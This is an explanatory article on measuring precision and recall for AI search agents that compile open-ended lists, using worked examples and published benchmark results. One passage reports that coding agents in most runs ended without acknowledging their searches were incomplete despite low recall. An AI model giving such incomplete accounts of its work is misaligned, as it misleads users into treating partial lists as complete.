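# Measuring precision and recall for search agents when the full set of correct answers is unknown

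## Why recall cannot be computed for an open-ended list

A search agent is an AI system that plans and runs many searches, reads what it finds and returns an answer. People use these systems to look up single facts and, increasingly, to compile lists. In November 2025, Parallel, a company that sells web-search tools for AI systems, launched a list-making service. Its announcement included the sample request "Find all semiconductor equipment manufacturers with facilities in Southeast Asia". This is an open-ended list question, meaning that it asks for every item that meets stated conditions, and nobody has a complete list to compare the answer with.

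Precision is the share of returned items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the agent returned. An evaluator can compute precision by checking each returned item. Computing recall also requires the total number of correct items, which nobody knows for an open-ended list. Much of the work of measuring a search agent goes into dealing with this missing number.

Parallel's service gathers candidates from an index of the web, tests each one against the conditions in the request, and looks up any extra details the customer wants about those that pass. Other systems split the search among several agents. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's 2025 account of a research system in which a lead agent hands parts of a question to subagents that search at the same time. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P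 500, that system found the right answers, while a single agent searching step by step failed. For the semiconductor request, such a system might split the work by country, with one subagent reading Malaysian business news and another going through Singapore's trade directories.

A list is harder to grade than a single answer because correct items may be missing from it. "What is the capital of France?" has one right answer, and a grader only has to look for it. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, a benchmark of 900 research prompts, note that even difficult earlier tests of search agents mostly used single-answer questions because these can be graded easily and objectively. Ranked search results are also easier to grade than a complete list, since the user reads the top few and doesn't mind that the 400th relevant page never appears. But someone who asks for every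 manufacturer will assume that a company left out of the answer does not qualify. That assumption can be very expensive for investors scouting for new drugs, who need to know about every candidate. Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues (2026) report in *Hunt Globally* that many candidates now originate outside the United States and surface mainly in regional, non-English sources. The team, which builds a scouting agent itself, puts the risk from overlooked candidates in the billions of dollars.

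### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose agents A, B and C each receive the semiconductor request. (The example is invented, and its numbers stay the same throughout.) A person or language model, called the grader, decides whether each company on the three lists is correct. A correct item is a distinct one that meets every condition of the question under the written rules, so a company that appears under two spellings counts once.

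| Agent | Distinct items returned | Correct items returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| B | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| C | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The agents' lists overlap, and together they contain 104 different correct companies. A alone found 36 of these, B alone 12 and C alone 8. A and B both found 24 that C missed, A and C both found 10 that B missed, and B and C both found 4 that A missed. All three found the remaining 10.

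The definitions are:

precision = correct items returned / distinct items returned

recall = correct items returned / all correct items that exist

A's precision is 80/100. Its recall is 80 divided by an unknown total. B and C found 24 correct companies that A missed, so the total is at least 104 and A's recall is at most 80/104, or about 77%. These results don't show how far below 77% it might be.

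F1 combines the two measures by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, which stops an agent from scoring well by returning everything. If 160 correct companies exist and an agent hands over a directory of 10,000 firms with all 160 somewhere in it, recall is 100% and precision 1.6%. An ordinary average would give that agent about 51%. F1 gives it about 3%. Putting the counts into the formula and simplifying leaves

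F1 = 2 × correct items returned / (distinct items returned + all correct items that exist)

and the unknown total is still there, in the denominator. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, give a general version of this formula, with adjustable weights on precision and recall. They note that in a large, changing body of documents nobody knows the total for an arbitrary query, which puts recall out of reach. For agent A, different totals would have these effects:

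| All correct items that exist | A's precision | A's recall | A's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 80% | 77% | 78% |
| 160 | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| 400 | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 8% | 15% |

Nothing on A's list changes from one row to the next. The grader gives the same hundred verdicts each time.

Schwartz and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require knowing the total number of correct documents. It rewards the number of correct documents found and subtracts a penalty for the share of wrong ones. In their tests, on questions with 2 to 15 relevant documents, it tracked the quality of a language model's written answers about as well as F did, better on some datasets and worse on others. Such a score may be enough for written answers, which can be good even when some relevant documents are missing, but it isn't enough for the semiconductor request, because the missing companies are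 part of what the customer asked for.

Precision is a poor guide to recall, as tests on collections with a known number of correct answers show. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) used collections of legal, medical, programming and fact-checking documents in which every document already had a label. Agents had to find all the documents of a given kind. Two of them ran on Codex, OpenAI's software for letting a model run commands and search files. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to their full size, average recall fell from 80% to 48% for one of these two agents and from 84% to 53% for the other, while their precision hardly changed.

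The largest collection held 290,956 pairs of a statement and a passage, and the task was to find every pair in which the passage contradicts the statement. One of the Codex agents returned 3,260 pairs, of which 2,057 were correct. Anyone could calculate this precision of 63% by checking the returned pairs. But the collection contained 11,638 contradictory pairs, so the agent's recall was below 18%, which could be calculated only because the collection was labeled.

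### What verdicts on the returned items leave open

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, put the problem in a form that shows how much is missing. They start from a fixed collection of candidate items. The agents return some of these, and the union of what they return is the pool. A grader judges everything in the pool and nothing outside it. Then let

- a be the share of the collection that lies in the pool,
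- p be the share of the pool that is correct, which is the pool's precision, and
- H be the share of the collection that is correct but lies outside the pool.

Correct items in the pool make up ap of the collection, and all correct items together make up ap + H. Hence

recall = ap / (ap + H)

The grader's verdicts settle a and p. They say nothing about H, except that the unseen correct items have to fit into the unseen part of the collection, so H can be anything from 0 to 1 − a. Recall falls as H rises. If H is 0, the agents found everything and recall is 100%. If H is 1 − a, every single item outside the pool is correct, and recall is

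ap / (ap + 1 − a)

Every recall value between those bounds is consistent with the same verdicts. Chang and Zhang illustrate this with a hypothetical conference that receives 1,000 papers. AI reviewers send 200 of them to human experts, who accept 120. So a is 0.2 and p is 0.6, and the share of acceptable papers that the AI reviewers sent to the experts lies somewhere between 0.12/0.92, which is 13%, and 100%. A bigger conference would not narrow this interval, because the calculation already treats a and p as exact, with no sampling error. The interval holds for any number of agents.

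The same formula applies to agent A alone. In counts, the lower end is 80 / (80 + the number of candidates A did not return). This is 8.2% for a collection of 1,000 candidate companies, 0.8% for 10,000, and 0.008% for a million. The open web has no fixed collection of candidates, and the lower end is zero for practical purposes.

Reasonable beliefs about H still leave an enormous range for A's recall, even after ruling out the unrealistic lower end, where every company missing from A's list makes semiconductor equipment. Suppose a million candidate companies lie outside all three lists. If one in 100,000 of them is correct, the agents together missed 10, the true total is 114, and A's recall is 70%. If one in 10,000 is correct, they missed 100 and A's recall is 39%. At one in 1,000, it is 7%. People can't tell by intuition whether the rate is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, and the grader's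 verdicts can't help, because they cover only companies that some agent returned.

### Why searching longer does not settle it

Running an agent until it finds nothing new does not show that it has found every correct answer. Gupta and colleagues point out that the agent has to decide when to stop without any signal that the search is complete, which means telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". Searches stop returning new results when the agent has found the whole set, but also when it has used all the search terms, languages and directories it came up with. An agent that searches for drug candidates in English could reach that point with most of the regional announcements unread.

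Lawyers have also stopped searching too early in this way. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) followed two lawyers and two paralegals as they searched nearly 40,000 documents for the defence in a corporate lawsuit. The lawyers required at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, and each search continued, often through several revisions, until the lawyer confirmed in writing that he or she was satisfied. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents that the searches had not retrieved. They found that precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. The recall figure was an upper bound, because they had looked for missed documents only in the parts of the collection where they expected to find many.

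Blair and Maron attribute the surprise to the users having seen only the retrieved documents, about four in five of which were relevant. Recall was low because the software worked well only if searchers could foresee the words that relevant documents would contain, and they couldn't. Today's agents rephrase their queries far more readily than a paralegal at a 1980s terminal, but they too see only what their searches return.

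They also tend to stop without warning that their lists may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found that in 184 of 200 runs by the two Codex agents, the final message never acknowledged that the search was not exhaustive, although these agents averaged only 63% and 70% recall. The third agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 82% recall, and in 72 of its 100 runs the final message said that the results might be incomplete. The absence of a warning was therefore not a sign of a more complete list. The Codex agents also had little evidence of what they had missed. On three of the tasks, between 84% and 98% of the documents they missed had never appeared in anything they read. When most of a correct document's text did appear, the document made the list 91% of the time.

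Repeating the whole search is a more serious check and can at least show that a list is incomplete. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent one open-ended cybersecurity request to Google's Deep Research agent ten times and extracted the named entities from each report, such as organisations, products and hacking groups. A typical report contained 162 of them. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of entities that appeared in both by the number that appeared in at least one, and the median was 0.12. Two reports of typical size with that overlap would share only about 35 entities. For most kinds of entity, new names were still appearing at a steady rate in the tenth run.

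The study tested one system with one prompt. The reports were essays that mentioned entities, not answers to a strict list question, and the study did not check whether each entity belonged there, so the 0.12 cannot be applied to the semiconductor request. The result does suggest that the point at which a single run stops can be fairly arbitrary. If the tenth run had added nothing, that would have shown only that this agent had run out of things it could find. A manufacturer whose only web page is in Vietnamese might still be missing from all ten reports.

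Judging every candidate closes the gap, because then a is 1 and there is no room for H. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their fixed collections, using a cheap model to read every document. It used 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the collections contained, and its recall was still only 81%. An agent that has read everything can miss a document only if it misjudges the document or the label is wrong. This method can't be used on the open web, where nobody can list every candidate.

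### Four ways round the missing total

Four methods produce a recall figure anyway, and each relies on an assumption. The simplest is to ask only questions whose total number of answers is known. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark, uses only closed sets of 8 to 40 members with an authoritative official list. Its recall scores are correct only if the official list is complete, and they carry over to the semiconductor request only if agents do about as well where no such list exists. Pooling treats the correct items found by several systems as the full set, which assumes that the systems together missed few items. Parallel uses this method for the 61% recall it advertises for its own service. Overlap estimates infer the number of missed items from how often separate searches find the same ones, and they need an assumption about how one agent's finds relate to another's. The last method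 is to audit a random sample of the items that no system returned. Chang and Zhang show that only judgments of items outside the pool can determine recall without assumptions about the agents. But the sample has to come from some collection, and for the semiconductor request somebody would first have to build one and assume that it contains the companies the agents missed.

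## Checking returned items and computing precision

All four methods start from verdicts on the items that agents returned, so a mistake at this stage affects recall as well as precision. The evaluator first writes down what counts as correct and what counts as one item, then merges duplicates, fetches the evidence, tests each condition, records a verdict, and finally divides to get precision. An evaluator who reads the lists before settling the rules can end up choosing the winner. For example, if only agent B returned distributors, deciding whether a distributor counts as a manufacturer also decides B's score.

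### Inclusion rules and a cut-off date

The request for semiconductor equipment manufacturers with facilities in Southeast Asia is ambiguous when applied to real companies. One firm makes only spare parts for etching machines, and another has a rented two-person sales office in Penang. The request doesn't specify whether either qualifies, so the evaluator has to decide both cases in writing before the grader starts.

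A sample condition in Parallel's announcement shows what a usable rule contains. The customer wants companies with a SOC 2 Type II certification, which is based on an auditor's report about how a firm protects data over a period of time. The rule excludes the weaker Type I, lists places to look (company security pages, audit reports, press releases), and treats the condition as unmet if the search finds no explicit mention of Type II. Most companies never publish a denial, so without that last part, one grader will reject a company for lack of evidence and another will give it the benefit of the doubt. However, the rule will count some companies as wrong because they hold the certificate but don't advertise it.

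For the semiconductor request, the rule might count a company as correct if it designs or builds machines for making, testing or packaging chips itself, and if it or a majority-owned subsidiary ran a factory, service centre or engineering site in a country on a specified list on 30 June 2026. Sales offices don't count. Under this rule both borderline firms are incorrect, and a reader who disagrees can see which clause to change.

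*VADE* (2026), a system that builds test questions for agents from professional sources, checks for ambiguity by giving the question to a separate model that has not seen the intended answer. That model looks for another definition that a primary source supports and that would materially change the answer. For a list question, two people can do much the same by judging ten borderline companies separately and rewriting the rule wherever they disagree.

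The date in the rule needs as much care as the definitions. In the question-answering tests of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the document a system cited used to set the date of the question (Dang, Lin and Kelly, *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*). "Ronald Reagan" was therefore a correct answer to a question about who the president is if the system cited an article from 1987, even if later articles supported George Bush. From 2006, the assessors used the date of the last document in the collection instead. The web has no last document, so the evaluator has to choose a date and put it in the question.

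NewsCatcher, which sells a news-event search service, gave each query in its first benchmark a window of 7 to 14 days, or 1 to 3 days for busy topics. Gupta and colleagues tied their prompts to a period or to a fixed source, such as the 2020 census, so that the answers would change less over time.

An evaluator needs to set both the date on which a company must meet the conditions and the date after which evidence no longer counts. Suppose a plant opened in March and the only report of it appeared in August. The company met the condition on 30 June, but no agent searching on that day could have known. *VADE*'s reviewers treat material from after the cut-off as unavailable, so they would count this company as an error. An evaluator who cares only about whether the list is true might accept it. Either rule is defensible if the evaluator applies it to every agent.

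### What counts as one item

A Japanese parent company and its Singapore subsidiary could count as one item or two. The same firm may also appear under its English name, its Japanese name and its name before a merger. Identifiers help because comparing them is much easier than deciding whether two names refer to the same company.

TREC's Entity track used homepages to identify entities. *Overview of the TREC 2010 Entity Track*, by Balog, Serdyukov and de Vries, describes a task in which systems had to find, for example, the recording companies that now sell the Kingston Trio's songs. The systems searched about 500 million web pages and returned a homepage for each company, whose address served as the company's unique identifier. Assessors gave most credit to a primary homepage, which the company controls, less to a page devoted to the company but run by somebody else, and none to Wikipedia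 pages or news articles. Using homepage addresses keeps firms with similar names separate and usually groups different spellings of one firm's name together.

An entity can have more than one homepage. Many companies run a separate site for each country, and the TREC assessors had to group equivalent homepages into classes. A smaller pilot in the same track identified entities by their addresses in public databases. One Philadelphia sports team had two such addresses, and the organisers warned that their set of addresses for any entity might be incomplete.

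The usual identifier for an academic paper is its DOI, a permanent code that the publisher registers. The evaluator also needs a rule for matching versions, since a preprint and the journal version of the same paper often have different DOIs. Events are harder because nobody issues identifiers for them. A strike that closes three factories could be one event or three, and NewsCatcher's queries about strikes, data breaches and workplace accidents all raise this problem.

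Identifiers also guard against the opposite mistake of treating two different things as one because they share a name. In *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees and Dang give the example of a question about the Taj Mahal, for which an answer about the Taj Mahal casino was wrong.

### Merging duplicates

Any merging method can combine different items or leave duplicates of the same item. Methods that reduce one error tend to increase the other, so it makes sense to start with the safest matches. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that organises published AI test results, matches names this way. It looks for the exact string in a table of known aliases, then compares the names in lower case with separators removed, then strips a short list of known endings and tries again. People review whatever is left. The list of endings is deliberately short because a longer one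 would merge different AI models. For company names, "Ltd" and "GmbH" are fairly safe endings to strip, but "Technologies" is not.

Matching the remaining names takes some judgment about meaning, and NewsCatcher reports on three ways to automate it. The first converted each record into numbers that represent its meaning and grouped records with similar numbers, but it was 60–70% accurate and missed too many duplicates. The second asked a language model to compare every pair, which was accurate but too expensive for large sets, since 1,000 records make 499,500 pairs. The company settled on grouping records by keyword, having Claude Opus 4.1 compare the records within each group, and repeating the process. It reports accuracy above 95% for this method. However, the method may never compare two records that share no keyword, as could happen when a manufacturer appears once in English and once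 in Thai.

With this method, NewsCatcher measured the share of each product's results that were distinct. It found 94.5% for its own product, then named CatchAll, 97.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research, 71.5% for Websets from the search company Exa, and 67.6% for Parallel. By this count, nearly a third of Parallel's results were duplicates. A high share doesn't prove that the merging works, although NewsCatcher presents its own 94.5% as proof. A method that missed every duplicate would report 100% for every product.

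A better test has a person check random samples of both merged pairs and items left separate. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a knowledge base built from a language model's output, reports both kinds of check. Its software's merges were correct 98% of the time when the entries had the same name and 91% of the time when the names differed. For 95% of entries, there was no duplicate among the 20 entries with the most similar names, although this check could miss duplicates with very different names. Matching can be far less accurate for other kinds of item. In *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution* (2026), which tested ways of matching product records, the best F1 on one large dataset was 0.186.

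Repeats can distort precision in either direction. Suppose agent A's raw output had 140 rows, because 40 of its 80 correct companies appeared twice. This makes the distinct share 71%, about what NewsCatcher found for Exa. There are three ways to count:

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every row, with repeats of correct companies as correct | 120 / 140 | 86% |
| Distinct companies only | 80 / 100 | 80% |
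| Distinct correct companies, divided by all rows | 80 / 140 | 57% |

Counting every row raises A's precision because A repeated correct companies. With 40 repeats of wrong companies instead, the same method would have lowered it to 57%. TREC's list questions used the calculation in the bottom row. The assessor marked one of several equivalent answers as distinct, and the others stayed in the denominator and lowered the score. This is sensible if the reader has to read through the repeats. Agent A's precision of 80% counts only distinct companies, which separates wrong answers from repeated ones. The evaluator can report the share of distinct rows next to it.

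The choice of denominator can noticeably change published precision. When NewsCatcher repeated its benchmark in March 2026, its own product returned 8,895 records, priced at ten cents each. The product found 4,807 distinct correct events, and its published precision was 63.2%, which implies a denominator of about 7,600. The other 1,300 or so records were presumably repeats. Dividing the correct events by all the records a customer would pay for gives 54%.

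Duplicates have to be merged a second time, across the agents' lists. The three lists contain 80, 50 and 32 correct companies, or 162 in total, but only 104 of these are different companies. Without merging across lists, the pool would appear to hold 162 companies, and A's 80 would be 49% of it instead of 77%. If the merging caught half of the 58 surplus entries, the pool would hold 133 and A's share would be 60%. Wrong merges make the pool too small. If the software mistook four companies that only B found for companies on A's list, the pool would shrink to 100 and A's share would rise to 80%. These errors don't change any agent's precision, so an evaluator who looks only at precision would not notice them.

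NewsCatcher ran this second pass in its first benchmark. The four products' correct events add up to 4,079, and merging across products reduced them to 3,755. This small reduction could mean that the products found mostly different events, or that the software failed to recognise many of the same events when they were worded differently. The totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Fetching the evidence and testing each condition

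*WANDR*, a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity for research tasks with many answers, automates the checking of returned items. Its checking program fetches the pages an agent submitted, standardizes names, removes duplicates, and then passes the items to a language model for judging.

Many agents and graders also supply a short quotation as evidence. The evaluator should confirm that the quoted words are on the page. *HANSEL* (2026) tested a tool that uses a language model to pick out evidence from the pages a web agent visited. Two people checked all 532 snippets it selected and found 446 valid, or 84%. Some of the invalid ones came from the model's own reasoning and appeared nowhere on the page. An ordinary text search catches this kind of error with almost no effort, at least when the evidence is a quotation.

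A grader can check whether the page the agent cited supports the item, or whether the item is correct according to any good source. Each check misses errors that the other catches. For example, a company may have sold its only Southeast Asian factory in 2024 but still list it on an old web page. An agent that cites this page passes the citation check, although the company no longer belongs on the list. An agent can also name a company that does qualify but cite an unrelated page, perhaps because it remembered the company from training and attached a plausible link. The company is correct, and only the citation check reveals that the customer can't rely on the link.

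| | Cited page supports the item | Cited page does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is correct** | Both checks accept | Only the any-source check accepts |
| **Item is wrong** | Only the citation check accepts | Both checks reject |

Automated citation checks are common because they need only one page per claim. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical one, FACT, which extracts statements and their cited web addresses from a report and has a model judge whether each page supports its statement. According to the paper, this doesn't establish whether the statement is true. A check that accepts evidence from any source, by contrast, depends on how well the grader searches. If the only proof of a factory is a notice in Vietnamese, a grader who searches only in English will reject a correct company.

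Precision, as defined for agents A, B and C, depends on whether the company meets the conditions, so it needs the any-source check. The citation verdict is worth recording too. The TREC assessors did something similar with a single set of labels. Besides "incorrect", they had separate labels for a right answer that the cited document didn't support and for an answer that the document supported but a later document contradicted. Only answers that passed every check could score.

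Each condition should get its own verdict. A grader who judges the whole item at once may be so satisfied that a company makes wafer-cleaning machines that it barely looks at where the factories are. Separate verdicts also show what is going wrong. If most of A's 20 wrong companies failed on location, the agent probably has trouble telling a sales office from a factory, and a change to its instructions might fix that. The verdicts combine as follows:

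| Makes semiconductor equipment | Has a facility in the region | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Yes | No | Wrong |
| No | Could not be checked | Wrong |
| Yes | Could not be checked | Could not be checked |

An item that fails one condition is wrong, even if it is unknown whether it meets the others. The grader can therefore save work by testing the easiest condition first and stopping at the first failure.

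### Items that nobody could check

"Could not be checked" should mean that the grader could not read the evidence, for instance because the page was behind a paywall or blocked automated visitors. If the grader read everything it could find and none of it concerned a factory, the inclusion rule applies, and under a rule like Parallel's the item counts as wrong. *WANDR* makes the same distinction for whole runs, giving a score of zero to a completed run that earns nothing and no score to a run in which the checking program broke down.

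In NewsCatcher's first benchmark, its software had to fetch the pages behind competitors' results and often failed. The company counted the items it could not fetch as correct, so as not to penalise competitors for its own fetching problems, and called them "forced" true positives. They made up 40–70% of the correct items for competitors, against 0.1% for NewsCatcher's own product, which already had the text of its articles.

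Exa's published precision in that run was 82.8%. If 40% of its correct items were forced, the items the grader confirmed support a precision of only about 50%. If 70% were forced, they support only about 25%. CatchAll's precision was 43.7%, and nearly all of its correct items had been checked. Exa was probably the more precise product, but the published figures don't prove it.

The remedy is to report two values. The lower one treats every unchecked item as wrong and the upper one treats every unchecked item as correct:

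lower precision = confirmed correct items / distinct items returned

upper precision = (confirmed correct items + unchecked items) / distinct items returned

Suppose the grader's first pass through A's list confirms 72 companies, rejects 18 and can't open the evidence for 10. A's precision is then between 72% and 82%. Leaving out the 10 unchecked companies gives 72/90, or 80%, which happens to be right for A. But this method is reliable only if companies with unreadable pages are correct as often as the others. That may not hold, since a dead link may well belong to a company that has closed.

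By March 2026 NewsCatcher could fetch about 94% of its competitors' pages, and the forced share of correct items had fallen to 6.4% for Exa and 16.8% for Parallel. It was 18.2% for the cheaper version of Manus, another AI agent, which NewsCatcher tested in a separate group. Removing the forced items from the published precision gives the lower values:

| Product | Forced share of correct items | Lower precision | Upper (published) precision |
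|---|---|---|---|
| Exa Websets | 6.4% | 78% | 84% |
| Parallel FindAll Core | 16.8% | 65% | 78% |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | 18.2% | 63% | 77% |

NewsCatcher warns that the published figures for Parallel and Manus are somewhat optimistic. On a page comparing its product with Exa's, Parallel (2026) quotes 83.7% for Exa and 77.7% for itself without the warning. The true gap could be anything from under one point to 19, depending on the items that nobody read.

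Checking more items narrows the range. The grader can try again the next day, look for an archived copy, search for another source, or ask a person to open the page in an ordinary browser. In the example, other sources showed that 8 of A's last 10 companies were correct and 2 were wrong, which brings the total to 80.

### Checking a sample of a long list

A grader can check all of A's 100 companies, but checking NewsCatcher's 8,895 records at five minutes each would take about 740 hours. For a list that long, the evaluator can judge a random sample and use it to estimate the precision of the whole list.

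Suppose an agent returns 3,000 distinct companies. The evaluator draws 100 at random and finds 80 correct. The estimate is 80%, but a different hundred would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses how different. The method that produces it will, in about 95 of every 100 such samples, give a range that contains the true precision. A good choice for shares is the Wilson interval, which keeps every value p of the true precision that satisfies

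|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of items checked. The expression under the root measures how much the share varies from sample to sample if the true precision is p. Solving for p when x of the n items are correct gives

(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

With x = 80 and n = 100, the root is √16.96, or 4.12, and the ends of the interval are 73.85/103.84 and 89.99/103.84, or 71% and 87%. The agent's 3,000 companies therefore include between about 2,130 and 2,600 correct ones.

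| Items checked | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 61% to 91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks. The length of the list hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 100 checks give about the same interval for a list of 300,000 companies as for a list of 3,000. If the sample covers half of the list, the interval is about 30% narrower than the same number of checks would give on a much longer list. If it covers the whole list, A's 80% is exact for that list, apart from any mistakes by the grader.

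The sample has to be random and come from the merged list. The first 100 rows may not be representative, since many agents list their most confident results first. In an unmerged list, a company that appears three times is three times as likely to be sampled.

Unchecked items widen the range further. If the first pass through a random sample of 100 had given 72 confirmed, 18 wrong and 10 unchecked, a cautious evaluator would take the lower end of the interval for 72 correct and the upper end of the interval for 82, giving a range of 63% to 88%. Most of this width comes from the sample size, but the rest can be removed only by reading the 10 unchecked pages or finding other evidence about them.

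### Averaging over several questions

There are two common ways to combine results across a benchmark's questions into one number. The evaluator can compute precision for each question and average the results, which counts every question equally, or pool all the returned items and compute precision once, which counts every item equally. TREC averaged its list scores over questions, and Gupta and colleagues also average over prompts. NewsCatcher's March benchmark weights large queries more heavily.

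Four example queries from NewsCatcher's first benchmark show the difference. Exa's counts here include the items that nobody checked.

| Query | CatchAll: correct / returned | Precision | Exa: correct / returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI funding | 290 / 518 | 56% | 64 / 64 | 100% |
| Labour strikes | 351 / 654 | 54% | 10 / 15 | 67% |
| Workplace accidents in Taiwan | 9 / 13 | 69% | 39 / 51 | 76% |
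| Data breaches | 316 / 690 | 46% | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| **Average of the four** | | **56%** | | **81%** |
| **All items together** | 966 / 1,875 | **52%** | 129 / 150 | **86%** |

Exa's lead in precision is 25 points by one method and 34 by the other, and both figures are correct. Pooling all items lowers CatchAll's precision because its largest list, on data breaches, was also its least precise. The Taiwan query accounts for a third of Exa's 150 items but only a small share of CatchAll's 1,875.

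The average per question suits someone who will ask one question and wants to know how good the list is likely to be. The all-item figure suits a customer who buys thousands of records and wants to know how many will be useless. A single random sample from all the lists estimates the all-item figure. A sample of 100 from CatchAll's 1,875 items would probably contain one item from the Taiwan query, or none, so an evaluator who wants the average per question has to draw a separate sample for each question. If the evaluator treats the items as independent, the interval for the all-item figure will also be too narrow, because an agent that misreads one question can get hundreds of items wrong at once.

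Empty lists also need a rule, because precision is undefined when an agent returns nothing. In March, NewsCatcher's cheaper product returned no records for one of its 32 queries. The evaluator can leave such a query out of the average precision or count it as zero. Leaving it out rewards an agent for returning nothing on hard queries, so a report that does this should also give the number of empty lists.

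Comparing an F1 score averaged over queries with one calculated from overall precision and recall can make progress look larger than it was. NewsCatcher's first post gives two F1 scores for CatchAll, 0.527 and 0.581. The second is calculated from the product's overall precision and recall. The first is probably an average over the 35 queries, although the post doesn't explain it. The March score of 0.705 comes from overall precision and recall, but NewsCatcher compares it with 0.527 and announces a 34% rise. Compared with 0.581, the rise is 21%.

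## Using questions with a complete answer list or a fixed quota

When the evaluator fixes a list of correct items before scoring, called an answer key, the length of the key replaces the unknown total:

recall = correct items returned / items in the answer key

Precision and recall are easy to compute from a complete answer list. The difficulty is in building the list, because someone has to find every correct item without relying on the agent under test and convince readers that nothing is missing.

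### Keys that people build

For *DeepSearchQA*, published in January 2026, the person who wrote a question also wrote its answer. According to Gupta and colleagues, three reviewers then researched each question without seeing that answer, and the team compared the results. Each difference was attributed to an error in the original answer, a reviewer's mistake, or an ambiguous question. The team discarded the ambiguous questions.

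This procedure catches careless omissions well but is much weaker on obscure ones. Suppose the original answer lacks an item that each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding. Three reviewers working separately will all miss it 12.5% of the time. If the item is so obscure that each has only a 10% chance, all three will miss it 73% of the time. They are even more likely to all miss it if they use the same search engine and language, because they then tend to miss the same things.

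*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 requests for large tables, half in English and half in Chinese. One is for a table of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue, and its answer key has 533 rows. The team at ByteDance started from real user queries and rewrote them until they were unambiguous. An annotator then searched for the complete answer and logged the time and the pages it took. The team dropped any question that a language model could answer from memory, and any that the annotator finished in under 10 minutes or with fewer than 10 web pages.

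In the last stage, a commercial agent answered the question, and both the grading software and human experts scored its answer. If the two scores were less than 95% similar, the team revised the question or the key. This stage can expose a gap in the key only if the agent happens to return the missing item and the expert recognises it as correct. Wong and colleagues relied more on several annotators repeating the searches and checking each other's work.

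In another test, ten people working alone each built tables for two questions, with no time limit and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. Only 4 of the 20 tables matched the key completely. A key that one person builds alone will therefore usually contain a mistake, at least for tables this large. Some mismatches could instead be errors in the key, and the 20% match rate doesn't show how many were. Because mistakes are so common, accurate keys take a lot of work to build. In a larger exercise covering 100 of the questions, the more accurate of two annotators needed an average of 2.33 hours and 44 web pages per table.

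### Keys that software builds from official lists

*Ko-WideSearch*, the Korean benchmark from June 2026, uses AI agents for most of this work. One agent designs a question about a set whose members an authority has already fixed, such as the winners of provincial elections, and searches until it has found them all. Its instructions call for sets of 8 to 40 members, and the 228 finished tables have 8 to 46 rows.

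A second agent, built on a different company's model, then receives only the question and compiles its own list. The table passes if the two lists agree with an F1 of at least 0.7, which is a lenient threshold. Two lists of 20 names pass if they share 14. In the worst case, the table has 20 correct names and the second agent finds those 20 plus 17 more correct ones. F1 is then 2 × 20 / (20 + 37), or 0.702, so a table with only 54% of the correct names would be accepted as complete.

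Such a large gap in the answer key is unlikely here, mainly because the questions fix the number of answers. Korea has 17 provinces and metropolitan cities, so anyone can check that a table of the winners of two rounds of elections has the required 34 rows. A native speaker also audited a sample of the tables for missing members, although the project did not formally study how often human annotators agree. A threshold of 0.7 would be poor evidence of completeness for lists without a fixed length, such as one of semiconductor equipment manufacturers.

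### Cells, rows and whole tables

Benchmarks with tables as answers can score one answer in several ways. *WideSearch* (2026), a results page from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models, includes a small example. The agent had to list the abortion clinics that operated within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, during 2024, with each clinic's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The answer key has six clinics and five columns, or 30 cells. The agent returned three of the clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one.

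| What counts as one unit | Right | Returned | In the key | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic | 3 | 3 | 6 | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| A row with every cell right | 2 | 3 | 6 | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| A cell | 14 | 15 | 30 | 93% | 47% | 62% |
| The whole table | 0 | 1 | 1 | | | Fail |

The row for clinics corresponds to the grader's scoring of agents A, B and C, which only have to name companies. In published tables, similar labels can refer to different rows. Wong and colleagues use "item-level F1" for the score on cells. *Ko-WideSearch* uses "Item-F1" for the score on members of the set, which here would be clinics.

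The most recent *WideSearch* results on OpenRouter's page come from August 2026. Each row below except the last gives one model's best result by F1 on cells. All four models used Perplexity's search engine with a budget of 25 turns. The last row gives the results from the test of people working alone.

| Model | F1 on cells | Whole tables right | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 21.0% | $0.83 |
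| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% | 22.0% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1% | 20.0% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 20.2% | $2.14 |
| One person alone (2025) | 82.4% | 20.0% | |

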